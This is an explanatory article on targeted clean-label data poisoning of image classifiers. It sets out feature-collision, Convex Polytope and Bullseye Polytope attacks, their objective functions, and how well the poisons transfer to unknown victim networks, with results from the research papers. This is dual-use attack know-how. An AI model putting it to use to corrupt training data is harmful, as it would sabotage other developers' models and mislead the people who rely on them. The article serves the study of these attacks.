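# How well targeted clean-label poisoning attacks work against unknown models

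## What is a targeted clean-label poisoning attack, and what does "black-box" mean here?

In a targeted clean-label poisoning attack, the attacker makes small changes to a few examples in the data that someone else will use to train a model. If the attack succeeds, the model misclassifies one particular input, chosen in advance by the attacker, while its other predictions change little. "Clean-label" means that a person checking the altered examples would still consider their labels correct, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labelling. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, whose developers often collect pictures from the open web. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term. In one of its experiments, poisoning lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%,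 too little for a routine accuracy check to reveal the attack.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tested an attack using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on 48,000 of the images and kept 500 others, fifty per class, for fine-tuning, a second round of training on a narrower set. They altered the first five ships among those 500 to try to make a network fine-tuned on the set label a certain frog photograph as a ship. They did not alter the frog photograph or include it in the training data. They repeated the test with fifty different frogs, starting from the same five ships each time.

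The frog photograph is the target. Ship is the base class, the class whose training images the attacker alters and normally also the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. The five altered ship images are the poisons. Zhu and colleagues call ship the "target class", while Shafahi and colleagues use that term for the target image's true class, which here is frog.

The perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon), is the most the attacker may change any pixel value. Zhu and colleagues set it at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large change, equal to 25.5 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt several attacks for a common benchmark and found that poisons made under this bound could look extremely noisy. They set the benchmark's bound at 8/255. The bound is a substitute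 for human judgement, and how clean a "clean-label" image looks depends on the value the experimenter chooses.

The other limit is the poison budget, the number of training examples the attacker may alter. Altering 5 examples out of 500 and 500 out of 50,000 both poison 1% of the data, but the two attacks are not equally hard. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed considerably, and in no consistent direction across attacks. A budget should therefore be reported with both the number of poisoned examples and the size of the training set.

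### Two nested optimisations

The attacker chooses the perturbations, the victim trains on the result, and only then does it become clear whether the attacker chose well. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

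The right-hand part is easier to read first because it describes ordinary training. There are N training images. The i-th image is x_i, its correct label is y_i, and Δ_i is the change the attacker adds to it. F is the network and θ its weights, so F(x, θ) is the network's output for an image x. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly an output fits a label. The victim looks for the weights that minimize the average loss ("arg min"). These trained weights are written θ(Δ) because they depend on the attacker's changes.

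In the left-hand part, the attacker looks for the perturbations Δ that minimize the trained network's loss on the target x^t with y^adv, the label the attacker wants. The set 𝒞 requires that no pixel change by more than ε and that Δ_i be zero for all but P images, where P is the poison budget. In the frog test, N is 500, P is 5, ε is 0.1 and y^adv is "ship". In the victim's half, every label y_i is correct and the target does not appear, so the attacker can affect how the target is classified only through θ.

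That makes the problem hard even for an attacker who knows everything. Calculating how one pixel of the third ship affects the network's classification of the frog would require differentiating through the whole training run, which is intractable for deep networks. Published attacks replace the nested problem with one that takes less computation. Some place the poisons at or around the target in the network's internal representation, as feature collision does. Others simulate a few steps of training, or craft poisons that push the weights in a direction similar to the one training on a mislabelled target would.

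The formula also treats F as given and training as having a fixed outcome, but a real victim's weights depend on a random starting point and the random order in which the images arrive. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) suggest treating the attacker's objective as an average over starting points and training paths. Against an unknown victim, the average would also have to cover architectures, datasets and training settings. No attacker can compute that average, so attackers compute poisons on surrogates, which are models of their own, and hope the poisons also work on the victim.

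### Three ways the victim may train

How much of θ the victim changes, and from what starting point, makes a large difference to the attacker.

In frozen-feature fine-tuning, the victim takes a pretrained network and trains only its last linear layer. The fixed part is the feature extractor, usually written φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its feature vector. Training on the poisons therefore doesn't change any image's feature vector. An attacker who has φ can calculate exactly where the poisons, the target and any known training images will lie in feature space, and is unsure only where the linear classifier will draw its boundary. In one of the Shafahi experiments, that classifier had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it was sure to fit every poison. An attacker without φ can't calculate these positions exactly, because poisons that are close to the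 target in one network's feature space may be far from it in another's.

End-to-end fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained network, but the victim updates every layer, so the feature vectors change during training, partly in response to the poisons. Shafahi and colleagues observed this with a single poison. The network adjusted its early layers until the poison's feature vector was back among those of ordinary images in its class, and the final decision boundary hardly changed. The attacker has to anticipate that adjustment, but the starting weights are fixed and the attacker may know them.

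A victim that trains from scratch begins with random weights, so the attacker has no pretrained weights to know when computing the poisons. This rules out a white-box attack in the usual sense, where the attacker knows both the architecture and the pretrained weights. The poisons have to work from any random initialisation and at whatever stage of training they are used. Huang and colleagues found that poisons computed on a single surrogate network overfit to its weights at that stage of training and did not work on newly initialised networks.

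The names for these regimes can also be misleading. "Transfer learning" often means only the frozen-feature kind, and "end-to-end training" in the papers by Shafahi, Zhu and their colleagues means fine-tuning from pretrained weights, although it sounds like training from scratch.

### What the attacker knows

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe how much the attacker knows about the victim, but each term combines several separate facts. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) lists four: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and the learned parameters. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) proposes a similar scheme that also includes how many of the features the attacker can modify. Its example is a commercial malware detector with a publicly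 known architecture and private training data, which none of the three terms fully describes. For image classifiers, where the input features are pixels, six items matter most.

- The architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of the layers.
- The weights. Knowing them is less far-fetched than it sounds, since many developers build on the same few public networks, as Shafahi and colleagues point out.
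- The pretraining data. In the main frog test the surrogates learned from the same 48,000 images as the victim. Those images also covered the same ten classes as the fine-tuning set, so the victim's feature extractor had already learned to tell frogs from ships.
- The fine-tuning data, or the whole training set if the victim trains from scratch. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, assume that the attacker knows none of the fine-tuning set apart from the poisons. That is stricter than most: in their survey, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, observe that existing attacks implicitly give the attacker the whole training set.
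- The training recipe: optimiser, learning rate, number of passes over the data, and augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images).
- The exact target image. Nearly every experiment grants this one without comment. Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target left to right after the poisons were finished, and the success rate of feature collision, 92% in their baseline, came down to 7%. Someone who wants a camera to misread a particular car does not have the photograph the camera will take.

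The usual labels mostly describe the first two items and don't cover the other four. Even for the first two, authors set the boundaries between labels differently.

| Work | Label | What the attacker lacks | What the attacker still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | White-box (as later papers describe it) | Training data | Architecture and weights |
| Zhu and colleagues | Grey-box | The victim's weights | The victim's architecture, among the surrogates; in the main test, the pretraining data |
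| Zhu and colleagues | Black-box | Architecture and weights | In the main test, the pretraining data |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | Black-box | Any access to the victim model; the fine-tuning data | By default, the pretraining data |
| Geiping and colleagues | Grey-box | Random start, image order, augmentation | Architecture |
| Geiping and colleagues | Black-box | The model inside a commercial service, Google Cloud AutoML | The dataset uploaded to it |
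| Schwarzschild and colleagues (fine-tuning tests) | Black-box | Architecture and weights | A different network, pretrained on the same data with the same recipe |
| Demontis and colleagues | Black-box | Training data, type of classifier, parameters | The input features and similar data |

The last row is the strictest, although Demontis and colleagues applied it to poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy rather than poisoning that makes it misclassify one image. The benchmark's version is much milder. Among the factors the benchmark controls, its unseen victims differ from the attacker's network only in architecture and the weights that come with it. If poisons fail there, unfamiliar pretraining data cannot be the reason. A future attack that did well there might still fail when the data or the training recipe is unfamiliar too.

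Even specialists use the term "black-box" inconsistently. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that the original Convex Polytope work by Zhu and colleagues (the attack in the frog test) did not consider a black-box scenario. But their own table of earlier experiments lists one for it, and Zhu and colleagues did test two architectures, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, that were not among their surrogate models.

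### No queries, and no trigger

"Black-box" has yet another meaning in the older and larger literature on evasion attacks. An evasion attacker alters the input to a finished model, for instance by adding faint noise to the frog photograph itself, and leaves the training data alone. Even when the model is a black box, the attacker can often send it images and train a substitute to imitate its answers, and the model does not change in the meantime.

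A poisoning attacker usually has nothing to query, because the victim's model doesn't exist until it has been trained on the poisons. An attacker could query an earlier version of a service that retrains regularly, but the black-box tests by Zhu, Aghakhani and their colleagues give the attacker no access to the victim at all. Zhu and colleagues see two handicaps compared with evasion. The attacker gets no feedback, and has to shift a decision boundary that the victim's model will learn only when it trains on the poisoned data. Success rates for black-box evasion with queries are therefore a poor guide to how well black-box poisoning can work. Zhu and colleagues also note an advantage for the poisoner, since a single set of poisons can reach more than one victim once it is in circulation.

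Poisoning also suits attackers who cannot control the test input. Shafahi and colleagues mention a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email, and a face-recognition system at a staffed security desk, where nobody can tamper with the picture.

That condition also separates the attack from a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses the training data to plant a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and then at test time adds the trigger to any input they want the model to get wrong. The attacker has to act at both stages, but one trigger can work on any number of images, including images the attacker had not seen when preparing the data. Some backdoors are also clean-label, and the same benchmarks often include both backdoors and targeted poisoning. Geiping and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as, in effect, a backdoor that only one specific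 image sets off.

This difference matters a great deal for judging black-box claims. The basic backdoor, as Goldblum and colleagues describe it, uses mislabelled images and a trigger patch that doesn't depend on any particular network, so any model that trains on enough of them can learn to associate the patch with the label. Poisons for a single unmodified target have no such general pattern for a model to learn, because the attacker computes them from the internal workings of particular surrogate models.

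## Why does feature collision work in the white-box setting and fail outside it?

The simplest way around the nested optimisation is to leave the victim's training out of the calculation. In *Poison Frogs*, Shafahi and colleagues look for an image that a person would accept as an ordinary member of the base class but whose feature vector almost matches the target's. They call this a feature collision, and they find the poison p by solving

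$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^t)\|_2^2 + \beta \, \|x - x^b\|_2^2$$

Here x^b is the base image, which the attacker starts from, and x^t is the target. The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space. The second is the squared distance between the poison and the base image in pixel space, weighted by β. A larger β keeps the poison looking more like the base image but leaves its features farther from the target's. This version has no hard perturbation bound, so only β limits how much the image changes.

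The search starts at the base image and alternates between two steps. One is ordinary gradient descent, which changes the pixels slightly in the direction that brings the features closer to the target's. The other takes a weighted average with the base image:

$$x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta \, x^b}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

where x̂_i is the picture after the gradient step and λ is the step size. If λβ is 0.01, each averaging step undoes about 1% of the accumulated change. The search can satisfy both terms because a deep network is so nonlinear that some very small pixel changes move the feature vector a long way.

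Before retraining, the pretrained network would put the poison in the target's class, because that is where its features lie. But the poison carries the base-class label, and the victim trains the last layer to fit that label. Suppose there are two classes, and the layer computes a score s(x) = w·φ(x) + c and chooses the base class when the score is positive. Then

$$s(x^t) \;\geq\; s(p) - \|w\| \, \|\phi(p) - \phi(x^t)\|$$

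With an exact collision, the last term is zero, so no linear layer can give the two images different labels. If the collision is only approximate, the target still gets the poison's label when the two images are closer together than the poison is to the decision boundary. The attack therefore works only if the victim's own φ places the two images close together and training fits the poison.

### One poison against a frozen extractor

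Shafahi and colleagues' first experiment met both conditions. They took InceptionV3, an image classifier pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and froze everything except the last layer. They then trained that layer from random weights to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each and a single poison. They repeated this with 1,099 different test images as targets, and every attack succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang, which estimated how much each training example influences a prediction, had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

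The success rate stayed at 100% when Shafahi and colleagues limited the change to 2 of the 255 brightness steps, and again when they added cats as a third class and attacked 100 targets.

Shafahi and colleagues compared the last layer's weights with and without the poison. The poison had rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass over the data. One poisoned image among 1,801 could do this because the layer was certain to fit every training example. The researchers warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

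### Fifty poisons against end-to-end fine-tuning

A single poison image failed when the victim updated every layer during training. The poison relies on small flaws in the early layers that let a slightly altered frog image produce an airplane's features. Training on that image with the label "frog" corrects those flaws, so it works against the optimization that made the poison.

The victim in this experiment was a scaled-down AlexNet, an older network design, with a test accuracy of 74.5% on CIFAR-10. To attack it, Shafahi and colleagues needed two things that the frozen extractor had not required. They used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, and before optimising they blended a faint copy of the target into every base image:

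$$x^b \leftarrow \gamma \, x^t + (1-\gamma) \, x^b$$

The opacity γ was usually 30%. For the attack to fail, the network had to learn features that separated the target from all fifty poisons, each of which contained a trace of it. Often it didn't, and training pulled the target into the base class along with the poisons, while the last layer's boundary turned by only fractions of a degree. The mechanism was different in the first experiment, where the target stayed where it was and the boundary moved.

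With 50 poisons, the attack got a bird labelled as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. For airplanes labelled as frogs, the success rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the fifty airplanes that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and the opacity of the overlay.

Shafahi and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. The attack failed when they made all the poisons from one base image, skipped the feature optimisation, or left out the overlay. They show this for only one airplane, so the result illustrates the effect more than it measures it. Huang and colleagues provide some support for the overlay result. They compared attacks under the same fine-tuning conditions and found that feature collision failed without the overlay.

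The overlay also makes the term "clean-label" less fitting. At 30% opacity it can shift a pixel by up to 76 brightness steps, more than nine times the later benchmark's 8/255 bound. Shafahi and colleagues consider the overlay hard to recognise at that opacity on CIFAR-10's tiny images, but concede that some of the frog poisons do not look clean.

The white-box result is also fragile. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the fifty-poison test with randomly chosen classes and longer fine-tuning, and the attack succeeded 92% of the time. They then changed parts of this baseline set-up, running 100 trials for each version. When they normalised the images and added random crops and flips during pretraining, success fell to 42%, or to 51% if they also switched to SGD, the more usual optimiser for such networks. Limiting perturbations to 8/255 reduced it to 7%.

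When the victim was ResNet-18, a more modern network, the attack succeeded 4% of the time, apparently with poisons recomputed for that network. Poisons computed on AlexNet also succeeded against ResNet-18 4% of the time. If the first set of poisons was indeed recomputed, ResNet-18 was hard to poison by this method whether or not the attacker knew the network, which is enough to explain the black-box failure. One possible reason is that a more capable network can more easily learn features that distinguish the poisons from the target, though nobody has tested this directly.

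Feature collision works even less well when the victim trains from scratch, because there is no pretrained extractor in which to arrange a collision. Huang and colleagues tested it on such victims, with altered dog images as poisons and bird images as targets, and the success rate was 0% at every poison budget.

### A collision in four coordinates

A small example shows how a perfect collision on one network can be useless on another. Suppose an image consists of four numbers, (a, b, c, d), and the attacker may change each by at most 0.2. The attacker's surrogate computes a single feature, a + 10b. The base image (−1, 0, 0, 0) has feature −1, and the target (1, 0, 0, 0) has feature 1.

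The real difference between the two images is in a, and an allowance of 0.2 can't close a gap of 2. But the surrogate multiplies b by ten, so if the attacker raises b from 0 to 0.2, the poison's feature becomes −1 + 10 × 0.2 = 1, which is an exact collision. The table gives the feature each of four possible victims would compute.

| Victim's feature | Base image | Target | Poison with b raised | Poison with b and c raised |
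|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + 10b | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a + 10c | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| a + 5b + 5c | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a + 10d | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

A victim that uses a + 10c still places the first poison at −1, with the other base-class images. If the attacker adds a second surrogate that uses a + 10c, the attacker will raise both b and c. The resulting poison works against both surrogates and the unseen victim that uses a + 5b + 5c, but has no effect on a victim that uses a + 10d. Adding surrogates helps only to the extent that the victim is sensitive to the same small changes as the surrogates.

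All four extractors agree on the clean images, so they would be equally accurate on ordinary data in which b, c and d stay near zero. The attacker could not tell from test accuracy which one the victim has.

The example also explains why one frog failed. A victim that starts with a + 10b and updates all its layers can shrink the 10 towards 0, which returns the poison to −1 without hurting accuracy on clean images. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related effect, in which poisons gradually lose their influence if the victim later retrains the model on new clean data. An overlay is harder to train away because it changes a, which the network needs to tell the classes apart. But a 30% overlay moves a from −1 to −0.4, three times the permitted change.

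Using a single feature is an important simplification, because the last layer then cannot relabel the poison without also relabelling every real image that has the value 1. Actual extractors have hundreds or thousands of features, so the last layer can usually relabel the poison without relabelling all of those images.

### Why collisions fail to carry over

The same survey still lists white-box access as a requirement of feature collision. That is slightly too strong, since the attack sometimes works on unseen networks, but few dispute that it tends to fail in black-box settings, which Aghakhani and colleagues describe as its major problem. Most of the explanations for these failures come from Zhu and colleagues, and the evidence for them is uneven.

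One explanation for why feature collision fails on unknown models starts from the fact that different extractors have different feature spaces. The features determine the best linear classifier, so networks that differ in accuracy must have different features. This proves only that the features aren't identical, and doesn't show how far from the target a particular poison will land in a second network's feature space.

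Better evidence comes from outside the poisoning literature. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those for a natural image. The network then classified the result as it had classified the original. When the match was at a late layer, people asked to sort the results into 16 categories did little better than chance. Other networks' accuracy on these images was a good predictor of people's accuracy. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that other networks don't, much as a + 10b doesn't distinguish the first poison from the target but a + 10c does. The study is good evidence that such mismatches exist, but weak evidence of how often they defeat a poison,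 because its images began as noise and their pixels could change without limit, whereas a poison stays close to a real photograph.

When the victim's feature space differs from the surrogates', a collision optimised on the surrogates has a generalisation error. The surrogates act as a training set and the victim as a test example, and pixel changes that work on the surrogates may do so partly by accident. Zhu and colleagues measured this for one target, an image of a frog, by tracking the collision loss on surrogates and victims during optimisation. With dropout, which disables neurons at random, the poisons reached a lower minimum loss on the victims, as one would expect if poisons made without it had overfitted to the fixed surrogates. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single target. For all fifty targets, Zhu and colleagues report success rates, which for feature collision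 never exceeded 50% on any victim, even with 18 surrogates, but success rates don't distinguish missed collisions from other causes of failure.

They also attribute the failure to the number of constraints. A collision requires every entry of the poison's feature vector to match the target's, which puts hundreds or thousands of constraints on each image, and each added surrogate brings its own set. Even at 200 features apiece, 18 surrogates would impose 3,600 constraints on a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values to adjust. Some constraints also conflict. In the four-coordinate example, no permitted change produces a collision under both a + 10b and a − 10b, because raising b moves the poison closer to the target under one and farther away under the other.

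A poison can work without matching the target's features exactly, so the count alone doesn't make the attack fail. But when Zhu and colleagues altered pictures of hooks to collide with a fish in feature space, a fish's tail became visible in one picture and almost a whole fish in another. In response, they designed an attack that only requires the poisons to surround the target in feature space.

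In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues placed 250 poisons among 2,500 fine-tuning images. Computing collisions on several networks instead of one lowered white-box success from 93% to 79% but raised black-box success from 17% to 69%. As a rough estimate, the extra constraints hurt the attack on the known network much less than the variety of surrogates helped it on unseen ones. An attack also doesn't have to match the target's whole feature vector to succeed. Huang and colleagues plotted the features for one of their own successful fine-tuning attacks, which used a different objective, and the poisons were nowhere near colliding with the target.

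The last explanation is that the victim's decision boundary moves during training, whereas an evasion attacker faces a fixed one. Shafahi and colleagues measured this movement only in white-box tests, where the frozen-feature attack succeeded by turning the boundary 23 degrees and the boundary hardly moved in end-to-end fine-tuning. For black-box failures, the explanation has been argued but not measured. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with a drawing in which two poisons lie closer to the target than any other training point does, yet the best linear separator still classifies the target correctly. By the inequality given earlier, that can happen only when the collision is inexact. In frozen-feature fine-tuning, a moving boundary can therefore make a nearly exact collision fail, but it can't prevent an exact collision in the victim's own feature space from working, provided training fits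 the poison.

An attacker can sometimes avoid these problems without knowing which extractor the victim uses. Goldblum and colleagues point out that because victims often start from public networks, an attacker can collect many of these networks and compute poisons that collide with the target in every one. If the victim's extractor is in the collection, the attacker has its exact weights. Success against such a victim would not be evidence that collisions transfer to extractors outside the collection.

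In *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Guo and Liu (2020) report success close to 100% for their attack, BlackCard, even with a surrogate that performs clearly worse than the victim. The attacker knows the task and the list of labels, but not the victim's architecture, weights or training data. BlackCard keeps both terms of the collision objective and adds two more. One pushes the poison's features away from the base image's. For the other, the attacker trains a pretrained network further with the target deliberately mislabelled, then requires that network to give the poison the base-class label with near certainty.

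Guo and Liu's explanation is less convincing than their results. They reason that a victim whose network extracts features at least as well as the surrogate will also find the target's features in the poison. The four-coordinate example shows that this doesn't always hold, because a + 10c is exactly as good as a + 10b on clean images but still leaves the first poison at −1. BlackCard's extra terms may well help, and Goldblum and colleagues say they make the attack carry over better than the original. But Schwarzschild and colleagues did not include BlackCard among the six attacks they ran on their benchmark, so its near-perfect success rate can't be compared directly with the rates they measured.

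## How far do ensembles and polytopes carry fine-tuning attacks to unknown networks?

The attack works if the target falls on the same side of the victim's decision boundary as the poisons. This does not require a feature collision, because the target can fall on that side even when the poisons are some distance away, provided they surround it. Zhu and colleagues based their attack, Convex Polytope, on this idea.

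A convex combination of several points is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. All such averages together form the points' convex hull, which is a line segment for two points and a triangle for three. Proposition 1 in the paper holds that the following two conditions are equivalent:

- Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons' feature vectors a certain label also gives that label to the target's feature vector.
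- The target's feature vector is a convex combination of the poisons' feature vectors.

The attack relies on the second condition implying the first. To prove this, let the poisons p_1 to p_k be ships. For every other class i, let m_i(z) be the classifier's score for "ship" minus its score for class i at the feature vector z. Both scores are linear, so m_i(z) = v_i·z + d_i for some vector v_i and constant d_i, and the classifier chooses "ship" when m_i(z) is positive for every i. If the target is a convex combination of the poisons with weights c_1 to c_k, then

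$$m_i(\phi(x^t)) = v_i \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,\phi(p_j) + d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j \big(v_i \cdot \phi(p_j) + d_i\big) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j \, m_i(\phi(p_j)) > 0$$

The constant d_i can move inside the sum because the weights add up to 1. The result is positive because it averages positive numbers.

If the target is outside the hull, at least one linear classifier labels every poison "ship" and the target something else. The attack may still succeed because the victim might learn a different classifier, but the proposition no longer guarantees success.

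The guarantee is also weaker in practice than it looks. The victim first has to learn to label the poisons as ships. Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that would make the victim overfit its 500 images, but when Aghakhani and colleagues used the same settings to test their own attack, the victims labelled only about 84% of the poisons as ships. The hull of five points also has at most four dimensions, while the feature space has hundreds. In a network that the attacker did not optimise against, the target will almost never be exactly inside the hull, so what matters is how far outside it is. If r is the gap between the target's feature vector and a point in the hull with weights c_j, then

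$$m_i(\phi(x^t)) \;\geq\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j \, m_i(\phi(p_j)) - \|v_i\| \, \|r\|$$

This is the earlier inequality for collisions, with a weighted average of the poisons in place of a single poison. Zhu and colleagues argue that a polytope tolerates more error than a collision because the target can be near any point of the hull, not just near one of the poisons.

### Computing poisons on many surrogates

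The attacker does not know the victim's φ, so Convex Polytope tries to surround the target in the feature spaces of m surrogates at once:

$$\min_{\{c^{(i)}\},\,\{p_j\}} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\| \phi^{(i)}(x^t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j^{(i)} \phi^{(i)}(p_j) \big\|^2}{\big\| \phi^{(i)}(x^t) \big\|^2}$$

Here i indexes the surrogates. The weights for each surrogate must be non-negative and add up to 1, and no pixel of a poison may differ from the same pixel in its base image by more than ε. Dividing by the size of the target's feature vector prevents a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. Each surrogate has its own weights, so the target can be near one corner of the polytope in one network and near the middle in another.

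This objective is much easier to satisfy than a collision. In the earlier example with 18 surrogates, each poison had to satisfy 3,600 constraints on its own. In Convex Polytope, five poisons satisfy the same number of constraints jointly, with 15,360 adjustable values in total. Zhu and colleagues report that these poisons show almost no trace of the target, unlike the hook pictures in which a fish was visible.

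The optimisation alternates between the weights and the poisons. With the poisons fixed, it finds the best weights for each surrogate by repeatedly taking a gradient step and moving the result to the nearest valid set of weights. With the weights fixed, it takes one gradient step on the poisons' pixels and cuts back any change larger than ε. Zhu and colleagues expected the search for weights to need far less computation than the pixel step, because there are only five weights per surrogate. Aghakhani and colleagues later timed the attack, and this search took about 15 of the roughly 17 GPU-hours needed for each target.

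More surrogates would presumably help further, but they all have to fit in memory. Zhu and colleagues therefore left dropout on while computing the poisons, so the poisons had to work on many slightly different versions of each surrogate. This significantly reduced Convex Polytope's loss on the victims for the one target whose loss they plot. The versions of each surrogate still share its architecture and trained weights, so they are probably much more alike than separately trained networks.

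### Results with frozen features

In the main test, the targets were the frog photographs described earlier, the base images were the same five ships, and the bound was 0.1. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 surrogates, three for each of six architectures (SENet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt29, DPN92, MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet), using different dropout rates. They attacked eight victims. Six were grey-box, with the same architectures as the surrogates but different random starting weights. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, were black-box.

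Convex Polytope's success rate was above or close to 50% on most of the eight victims, while feature collision's never exceeded 50%. In a later presentation, Aghakhani and colleagues put the average improvement over feature collision at 20%. Both attacks used the same surrogates, base images and targets, so this is good evidence that surrounding the target works better than colliding with it.

The result is weaker evidence about unknown networks. Both black-box victims had close relatives among the surrogates, since ResNet18 is a smaller relative of ResNet50 and DPN92 combines the connection patterns of ResNets and DenseNets. Every network was also trained on the same 48,000 images with nearly the same recipe. With fifty targets, a success rate near 50% on a single victim has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which does not include variation from choosing other ships or retraining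 the victim.

### Results when the victim updates every layer

The same attack almost never worked under end-to-end fine-tuning when the poisons were computed only on the last layer's features. Zhu and colleagues used 12 surrogates and left MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet out of the surrogate set, which made four of the eight victims black-box. The poisons never worked on ResNet50, even though it was one of the surrogate architectures. Their success rate was highest on ResNet18, which was not a surrogate architecture.

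Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how well each network generalises. All the poisons come from one class, so a capable network can learn features that separate them from the target, while a less capable one such as ResNet18 is less likely to. They had found the opposite with frozen features, where victims that generalised better were more vulnerable. An attacker therefore can't judge a victim's vulnerability from its accuracy without also knowing how the victim will train.

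Their solution was to surround the target at several depths in the network. They divided each surrogate into blocks and applied the objective to the output of every block:

$$\min_{\{c_l^{(i)}\},\,\{p_j\}} \; \sum_{l=1}^{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\| \phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x^t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{l,j}^{(i)} \phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(p_j) \big\|^2}{\big\| \phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x^t) \big\|^2}$$

where φ_{1:l} is the part of the network from the input up to block l. A linear classifier using features from an early block generalises worse than one using the final features, so Zhu and colleagues expected the target to be easier to pull away from its own class there. Each block also acts as an additional, shallower surrogate. With this version, success rates exceeded 60% on all four grey-box victims.

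GoogLeNet remained very difficult to attack. Zhu and colleagues suggest that its architecture is too different from the surrogates' for the polytope to survive the victim's training. That's plausible, but GoogLeNet was one of the surrogate architectures in the frozen-feature test, so the two tests differ in more than how the victim trained. Repeating the end-to-end test with GoogLeNet among the surrogates would show whether GoogLeNet itself is hard to poison or whether the difficulty comes from the attacker not having seen its architecture.

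### Bullseye Polytope puts the target in the middle

Convex Polytope's loss is zero as soon as the target is inside the hull, so minimising it doesn't move the target further in. Aghakhani and colleagues observed that the target tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between the surrogates and the victim can put it outside.

Suppose there is only one feature and the target is at 0. The target lies between poisons at −1 and 3, and also between poisons at −2 and 2, so Convex Polytope's loss is zero for both pairs. If the victim's network leaves the poisons where they are but moves the target to −1.5, only the second pair still contains it, while at 2.5 only the first pair would. The attacker doesn't know which way the target will move, and the second pair has the better worst case because it tolerates a shift of up to 2 in either direction, while the first tolerates a shift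 of only 1 to the left.

Aghakhani and colleagues therefore fix every weight at 1/k, so that the loss is zero only when the poisons' average matches the target:

$$\min_{\{p_j\}} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\| \phi^{(i)}(x^t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \phi^{(i)}(p_j) \big\|^2}{\big\| \phi^{(i)}(x^t) \big\|^2}$$

The bound on the pixels stays the same. In the example, the poisons at −1 and 3 average 1, so they still have a loss to reduce, while the poisons at −2 and 2 average 0. Zhu and colleagues described ensemble feature collision as the special case of their own objective with equal weights, but Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this is wrong. Ensemble collision moves each poison to the target separately, whereas equal weights constrain only the average. The poisons at −2 and 2 therefore satisfy the equal-weights objective even though neither is close to the target.

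Fixing the weights also saves time, because the attack no longer has to search for them. Computing one set of five poisons on 18 surrogates for 4,000 steps took 1,002 minutes with Convex Polytope and 47 minutes with Bullseye Polytope. The equal-weights loss varies more from step to step when dropout is on, so Aghakhani and colleagues also tested versions that average each poison's features over three or five random draws. These took 88 and 141 minutes, respectively.

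Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from making the weights equal or just from fixing them. They tried nine other fixed sets of weights, ranging from 90% of the weight on a single poison to nearly equal weights. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, especially on ResNet18 and DenseNet121.

This supports centring, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. When most of the weight is on one or two poisons, the attack depends on the victim learning those poisons, and the victims mislabelled about 16% of them. Spreading the weight evenly would reduce that risk wherever the target was.

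### What the Bullseye Polytope figures measure

With frozen features, the three-draw version made the victim label the frog as a ship in 47.25% of trials, averaged over the fifty frogs and eight victims. Six of those victims were grey-box, so the average is weak evidence about unknown architectures. The two black-box victims would have averaged 24% if the grey-box success rate had been 55%, and 54% if it had been 45%. Aghakhani and colleagues plot the eight victims separately, but the black-box plots cover only two networks, each with close relatives among the surrogates.

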